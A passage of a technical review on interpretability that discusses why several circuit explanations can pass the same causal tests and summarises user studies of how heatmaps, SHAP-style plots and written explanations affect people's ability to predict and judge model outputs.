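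Part of the problem is that some tests are too weak. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) gives an example in which nodes A and B each copy an input X, and the output is 1 if either node is 1. A one-node circuit sets the other node to zero. The table shows the output when X = 1.

| | No change | A set to 0 | B set to 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Circuit with A only | 1 | 0 | 1 |
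| Circuit with B only | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Circuit with both | 1 | 1 | 1 |

All three circuits reproduce the model's normal output, and choosing the smallest leaves a tie between the circuit with only A and the one with only B. Changing one node at a time rules out both, leaving only the circuit that contains A and B. More demanding tests can therefore rule out some explanations, although the 159 placements for XOR had already passed every patch that Méloux and colleagues tried.

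More flexible methods make the tests easier to pass. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025), which covers a competition based on MIB, reports substantial gains from methods that look for variables in curved, non-linear patterns of activations. But in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved that, under fairly mild assumptions, any network can be matched to any algorithm if such patterns can be arbitrarily complicated. They reached a perfect patching score on the Mary-and-John task using language models with random parameters. A high score may therefore reflect the flexibility of the search. Trained models needed less complicated patterns for a perfect match, so it helps to report how complicated a pattern the method needed.

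Researchers still dispute whether the problem matters in larger models. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) found different circuits for the same task in Pythia models with up to 1.4 billion parameters, but concluded that they implemented the same function. If so, the differences are mostly harmless. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) reports that its circuits were not interchangeable. Both papers may be right, because the first varied the inputs and the second varied the researchers' choices of analysis. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) shows that some of the variation comes from the estimation method. The circuits found by its own method, CEAP, were at least as consistent across fresh samples of data as those found by attribution patching with integrated gradients.

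Other replies question whether an explanation has to be unique. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) argues that it can't be, because one can describe the same circuit in more or less detail. This is true, but Méloux and colleagues found conflicting accounts even at a fixed level of detail. They also discuss a more practical reply, that an explanation may be good enough if it lets people predict and control the model. By that standard, an engineer could use either algorithm for XOR as long as it correctly predicted the effect of an edit.

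Researchers can also make narrower claims. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) points out that a circuit can be sufficient for a behaviour without being necessary. According to the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), circuits are rarely small, necessary and sufficient at once, and they typically account for 60 to 80% of the variation in a behaviour. *Position* (2026) argues that researchers should disclose the assumptions behind their causal claims.

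Yavuz patched all 4,096 subsets of each reported group of 12 neurons to measure how much of the group is needed to change a model's preference. On the *Lion King* question, four neurons were enough to change one model's preference from Scar to Simba, while the other two models needed seven and eight. In 17 of the 28 cases where the full group changed the preference, two subsets with no neuron in common could each change it alone. This happened in 13 of the 15 cases where the model modestly preferred the right answer, but in 4 of the 13 where it strongly preferred it. Yavuz chose the cutoff between modest and strong after seeing some of the results, so the pattern should be confirmed on new questions.

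## Whether a more accurate explanation helps people

Two different explanations of a network can pass the same tests, so testing the model doesn't always settle which one to use. Some researchers therefore judge explanations by what people can do with them. For example, a researcher can check whether loan officers who have seen an explanation of a bank's model predict its outputs better, catch more of its errors or make better decisions, even though there is no correct answer to compare the explanation with. Asking people which explanation they prefer is not enough, because they often choose the one that matches their intuition.

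Most studies use one of four tasks. The names of the first two come from work by Hase and Bansal in 2020, which *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) summarises.

- *Forward simulation.* People predict the model's output on new inputs.
- *Counterfactual simulation.* People see an input, its output and an explanation, then predict the output after a change to the input.
- *Error detection.* People judge which of the model's outputs are wrong.
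- *Appropriate reliance.* People get the model's advice and make the decision themselves. They should follow the advice when it is right and override it when it is wrong.

Only the simulation tasks measure understanding of the model directly. A radiologist may catch a model's mistakes from knowledge of X-rays alone.

Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021), in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, turn forward simulation into a score for explanation methods:

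utility = accuracy of people who learned with explanations / accuracy of people who learned without them

In one of their tests, people who had studied 15 images with Grad-CAM heatmaps correctly predicted a network's output 84.1% of the time, compared with 62.9% for people who had studied only the images and outputs. The utility after 15 images was 1.34.

### Making an explanation gradually less correct

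Real explanation methods differ in appearance as well as correctness, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of correctness. In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) varied correctness alone. Each curve they generated was a 200-point random walk with a 30-point-wide peak (class A) or valley (class B) added at a random place. The random walk also produced peaks and valleys of similar size, so participants could not easily find the added one by eye.

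Instead of a trained model, Baer and colleagues used an "AI" that always gave the class of the added shape, so the correct explanation was a heatmap over that shape. They made the heatmap less correct by moving it sideways until it covered only 85%, 70% or 55% of the shape. They also added some noise at every level of correctness to make the heatmap look like a real attribution.

They recruited 200 people with university degrees online and assigned about 50 to each level. Participants predicted the AI's class for 20 practice curves with feedback, then for 20 test curves without it. The heatmap stayed on the screen but couldn't reveal the class, because it showed only where to look. In the table, Cohen's d is the difference in means divided by the typical spread between people. Guessing would give 50% accuracy.

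| Overlap | Accuracy | Difference from full overlap (95% interval) | Cohen's d | Named the right pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 69.0% | – | – | 14 of 51 |
| 85% | 62.5% | −6.6 points (−14.8 to 1.7) | −0.31 | 17 of 51 |
| 70% | 54.4% | −14.6 points (−22.2 to −7.0) | −0.76 | 4 of 50 |
| 55% | 52.5% | −16.5 points (−24.0 to −9.0) | −0.87 | 2 of 48 |

Correctness clearly mattered, since people with the two worst heatmaps did little better than guessing. The result for 85% correctness is inconclusive because the true effect could be a loss of three test curves in 20 or no loss at all. The study therefore doesn't show that small differences in correctness are harmless.

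Baer and colleagues interpret the small drop in accuracy between the 70% and 55% conditions as a sign of a threshold, below which further errors do no damage. But accuracy in the 70% condition was already close to chance, so it had little room to fall.

Scores were also split in a way the averages don't show. With fully correct heatmaps, 23 of 51 people got at least 80% of the test curves right, while many others stayed near 50%. At 70% and 55% overlap, nobody got more than 75% right. Less correct heatmaps therefore reduced the number of people who learned to predict the AI, rather than lowering everyone's score slightly. At 70% overlap, the heatmap had moved by only nine points and still covered the middle of the shape. Someone who already knew the rule could probably have used it, so the shift may mostly have made the rule harder to learn.

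Participants' own ratings reflected little of this. The share who agreed that they understood the AI fell from 59% with correct heatmaps to 40% at 70% overlap and 37% at 55%, although people in the last group could barely predict the AI. A satisfaction survey would therefore have overstated how well they understood it.

The study had no group without heatmaps, so it can't show whether a heatmap with 70% overlap is worse than no heatmap. Real methods also make other kinds of errors, such as scattering attribution over irrelevant features.

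### Comparing several methods on one model

*What Makes for a Good Saliency Map?* (Kares, Speith and colleagues, 2025) compared one model-agnostic method, LIME, with two model-specific ones on the same image network. Each of the 166 participants saw heatmaps from one method. For each of 12 kinds of object, they studied three images with heatmaps, estimated how often the network classified that kind correctly, and predicted which of six more images it would classify correctly. The last column gives the deletion score, where lower is better.

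| Method | Average error in estimated accuracy | Wrong predictions | Deletion score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 18.1 points | 37% | 0.127 |
| Guided Backpropagation | 20.3 points | 39% | 0.069 |
| LIME | 21.3 points | 40% | 0.128 |

Of the three methods, Grad-CAM helped people most, although its lead over Guided Backpropagation in the second task could be due to chance. Guided Backpropagation had the best scores on four of seven automatic metrics, even though its heatmaps barely change when someone scrambles a network's parameters. Trust and satisfaction did not differ between the methods, so a survey would not have distinguished them. The study had no comparison group without heatmaps, so it can't show that any of the methods was better than no heatmap.

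Kares and colleagues also checked whether people made better estimates with heatmaps that had better metric scores. For LIME and Guided Backpropagation, better deletion scores were associated with better estimates. But for LIME and Grad-CAM, people did better with less stable heatmaps, which get worse scores on stability metrics. These associations are weak evidence about the metrics because they rest on only 12 kinds of object, which differ in many other ways.

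Colin and colleagues included people who saw no explanation. They tested 1,150 people on three tasks, with about 30 people per method in each task, and hid the explanations during the test. One network distinguished huskies from wolves largely by the background, another identified two families of leaves, and a third often confused two species of fox. The bottom row of the table covers heatmaps that didn't depend on the network.

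| Explanation | Husky or wolf | Leaves | Foxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 1.34 | 1.10 | 0.90 |
| Occlusion | 1.22 | 1.10 | 0.92 |
| SmoothGrad | 1.20 | 1.13 | 0.93 |
| Integrated Gradients | 1.15 | 1.11 | 0.98 |
| Gradient | 1.06 | 1.13 | 1.00 |
| Gradient times input | 1.06 | 1.05 | 0.95 |
| Unrelated heatmap | 0.95 | 1.02 | 0.94 |

The gradient was one of the least useful methods for the wolves and one of the most useful for the leaves, and no method helped with the foxes. Deletion scores did not predict which methods would be useful. Colin and colleagues suggest that heatmaps fail on the foxes because they show which parts of the image affected the network's output, but not which features of those parts mattered. A person who sees snow highlighted can guess the rule, but a highlighted ear doesn't show whether the network responded to its shape, colour or edge.

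### Trust and reliance

Trust is a poor measure of an explanation because a good explanation of an untrustworthy model should lower people's trust in it. Kaufman, Endres and colleagues (2025), in *Your Model Is Unfair, Are You Even Aware?*, showed 438 people a loan model that favoured men, using six kinds of plot from tools such as SHAP, LIME and dalex. People who understood the model better trusted it slightly less (a correlation of −0.28), mainly because they were more likely to notice the bias. In a follow-up experiment, the researchers redesigned a plot so that people noticed less bias, and trust rose although the model was the same. A toolkit that ranked explanations by trust would rank the redesigned plot above the original.

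All six plots used SHAP's order and values, so the differences came from the presentation. People scored 41.2 for comprehension with the LIME-style bar chart and 23.9 with dalex's curves, which show how the prediction changes with each feature. Researchers who keep each tool's own plots in a user study can therefore mistake a better chart for a better explanation method.

Explanations can also improve decisions without helping people judge the advice. Suppose an AI is right 80% of the time on yes-or-no questions, and an explanation makes people accept 5 percentage points more of both its right and its wrong advice. Their accuracy rises by 0.8 × 5 − 0.2 × 5 = 3 points, although they are no better at telling when the AI is wrong. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), written explanations raised appropriate reliance by 2.1 to 3.8 points. But people overrode wrong advice 37.7% of the time with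 explanations and 40.0% without them, a difference that could be due to chance.

*Explanations are a Means to an End* (Guo, Ustun and Hullman, 2025) reanalyses an experiment in which people tried to spot fake hotel reviews. Highlighting words with LIME raised accuracy by 10 points, and highlighting words at random raised it by 7. The paper also cites a meta-analysis of 370 effect sizes from 106 experiments on AI-assisted decisions, which found no significant improvement from explanations.

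Some explanations do help. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), people answered questions from the LSAT, the US law school entrance test, with advice from an AI. Explanations written by a language model raised their accuracy from 48.5% to 72.5% and the share of the AI's errors they corrected from 27.5% to 47.5%. These explanations may have helped because a reader can check a written argument against the question. Such an argument can be useful without being faithful, since it doesn't have to describe how the AI reached its answer.

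### When prediction tasks penalise false explanations

A faithful explanation can be useless. As Colin and colleagues point out, a list of all a network's parameters is completely faithful, but nobody could use it. Faithfulness depends only on whether the explanation is right about the model, but usefulness also depends on the reader and the task.

Supporters of prediction tasks reply that an explanation's usefulness is closely tied to its accuracy, because someone who believes a false explanation will predict the wrong outputs. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) even treats usefulness for prediction as a special case of faithfulness. Baer and colleagues' results support the reply, since displaced heatmaps made people worse at predicting.

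Whether a more accurate explanation helps people predict a model's output better depends on the test inputs. Suppose a model follows a complicated rule, and people given the correct explanation apply it successfully 60% of the time and otherwise guess between two outputs. They are right 80% of the time, because half of their guesses are correct. Now suppose other people are given a simple false explanation that everyone can apply and that matches the model on 90% of ordinary inputs. They are right 90% of the time on those inputs. If the researcher instead chooses inputs so that the false explanation is wrong on half of them, these people are right only 50% of the time, while people given the correct explanation are still right 80% of the time.

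Correlated features make such false explanations common. The model in the earlier example adds wages and rental income. A user who thought it used the total-income column would still predict almost every decision correctly, just as that explanation gets a perfect AXE score. Counterfactual simulation can expose the mistake. If the researcher changes only the total-income column, the user will expect the decision to change, but it will stay the same.

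The explanation must also not give away the answer. If a heatmap were red for one class and blue for the other, people could predict the class without learning anything about the model. Colin and colleagues avoided this by hiding explanations during the test, and Baer and colleagues by making the heatmap's position independent of the class. People can also predict an accurate model's output by recognising the animal in the photograph, so Colin and colleagues made sure the network was wrong on half the wolf and fox images.

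Even under these conditions, a low score doesn't prove that an explanation is false. *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* proves that even many correct explanations may reveal nothing about an arbitrarily complicated model's other predictions. People can also score well without describing the pattern correctly. Of the 23 people who did best with fully correct heatmaps in the study by Baer and colleagues, nine described the wrong pattern and two described none. Some may have known the rule without being able to put it into words, but an auditor who needs to write down what a model relies on would have to test separately whether people can state the rule.

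### What a toolkit would have to report

A single usefulness score would hide the differences between tasks. A toolkit would need to report results separately for each task so that users could choose a method that suits theirs.

| The user wants to | Participants' task | Result to report |
|---|---|---|
| anticipate decisions | predict outputs on new inputs | accuracy with the explanation hidden |
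| know what a change would do | predict outputs after one feature changes | accuracy, including changes to correlated features the model ignores |
| catch errors | accept or override advice | acceptance of right and wrong advice, separately |
| decide whether to deploy the model | estimate its accuracy | distance from the true accuracy |

The toolkit would have to compare each result with results from people who saw no explanation and people who saw a meaningless one, since random highlighting helped almost as much as LIME on the hotel reviews. It would also have to use the same plot for every method where possible, and report who the participants were and how widely their scores varied. It should report a faithfulness score alongside these results, because a lender that has to tell an applicant the reasons for a refusal needs true reasons, even if false ones would satisfy the applicant just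 as well.

Guo and colleagues add that a method can fail because the task leaves no room for improvement. They propose estimating the best decisions anyone could make from the available information, then measuring how far people fall short without an explanation. On the hotel reviews, people working alone did poorly and explanations helped. When people judged whether product reviews were positive, the explanations added little to what people had already worked out, and accuracy changed by at most 2 points. Reporting only the second result would make a toolkit's methods look worse than they are.

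Language models may be poor substitutes for human participants because they can predict a model's output without using the explanation, as *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* warns. In *Quality Without Usefulness* (Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues, 2026), language models judged an energy forecast with and without a written explanation of its SHAP values. The explanation didn't make them more accurate on any of five tasks, but this result may not hold for people.

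Colin and colleagues put the cost of testing people at only about $50 per method for each task. But their participants were online volunteers looking at images of wolves and leaves, and the results may not carry over to doctors or loan officers, who know their subject and have more at stake.
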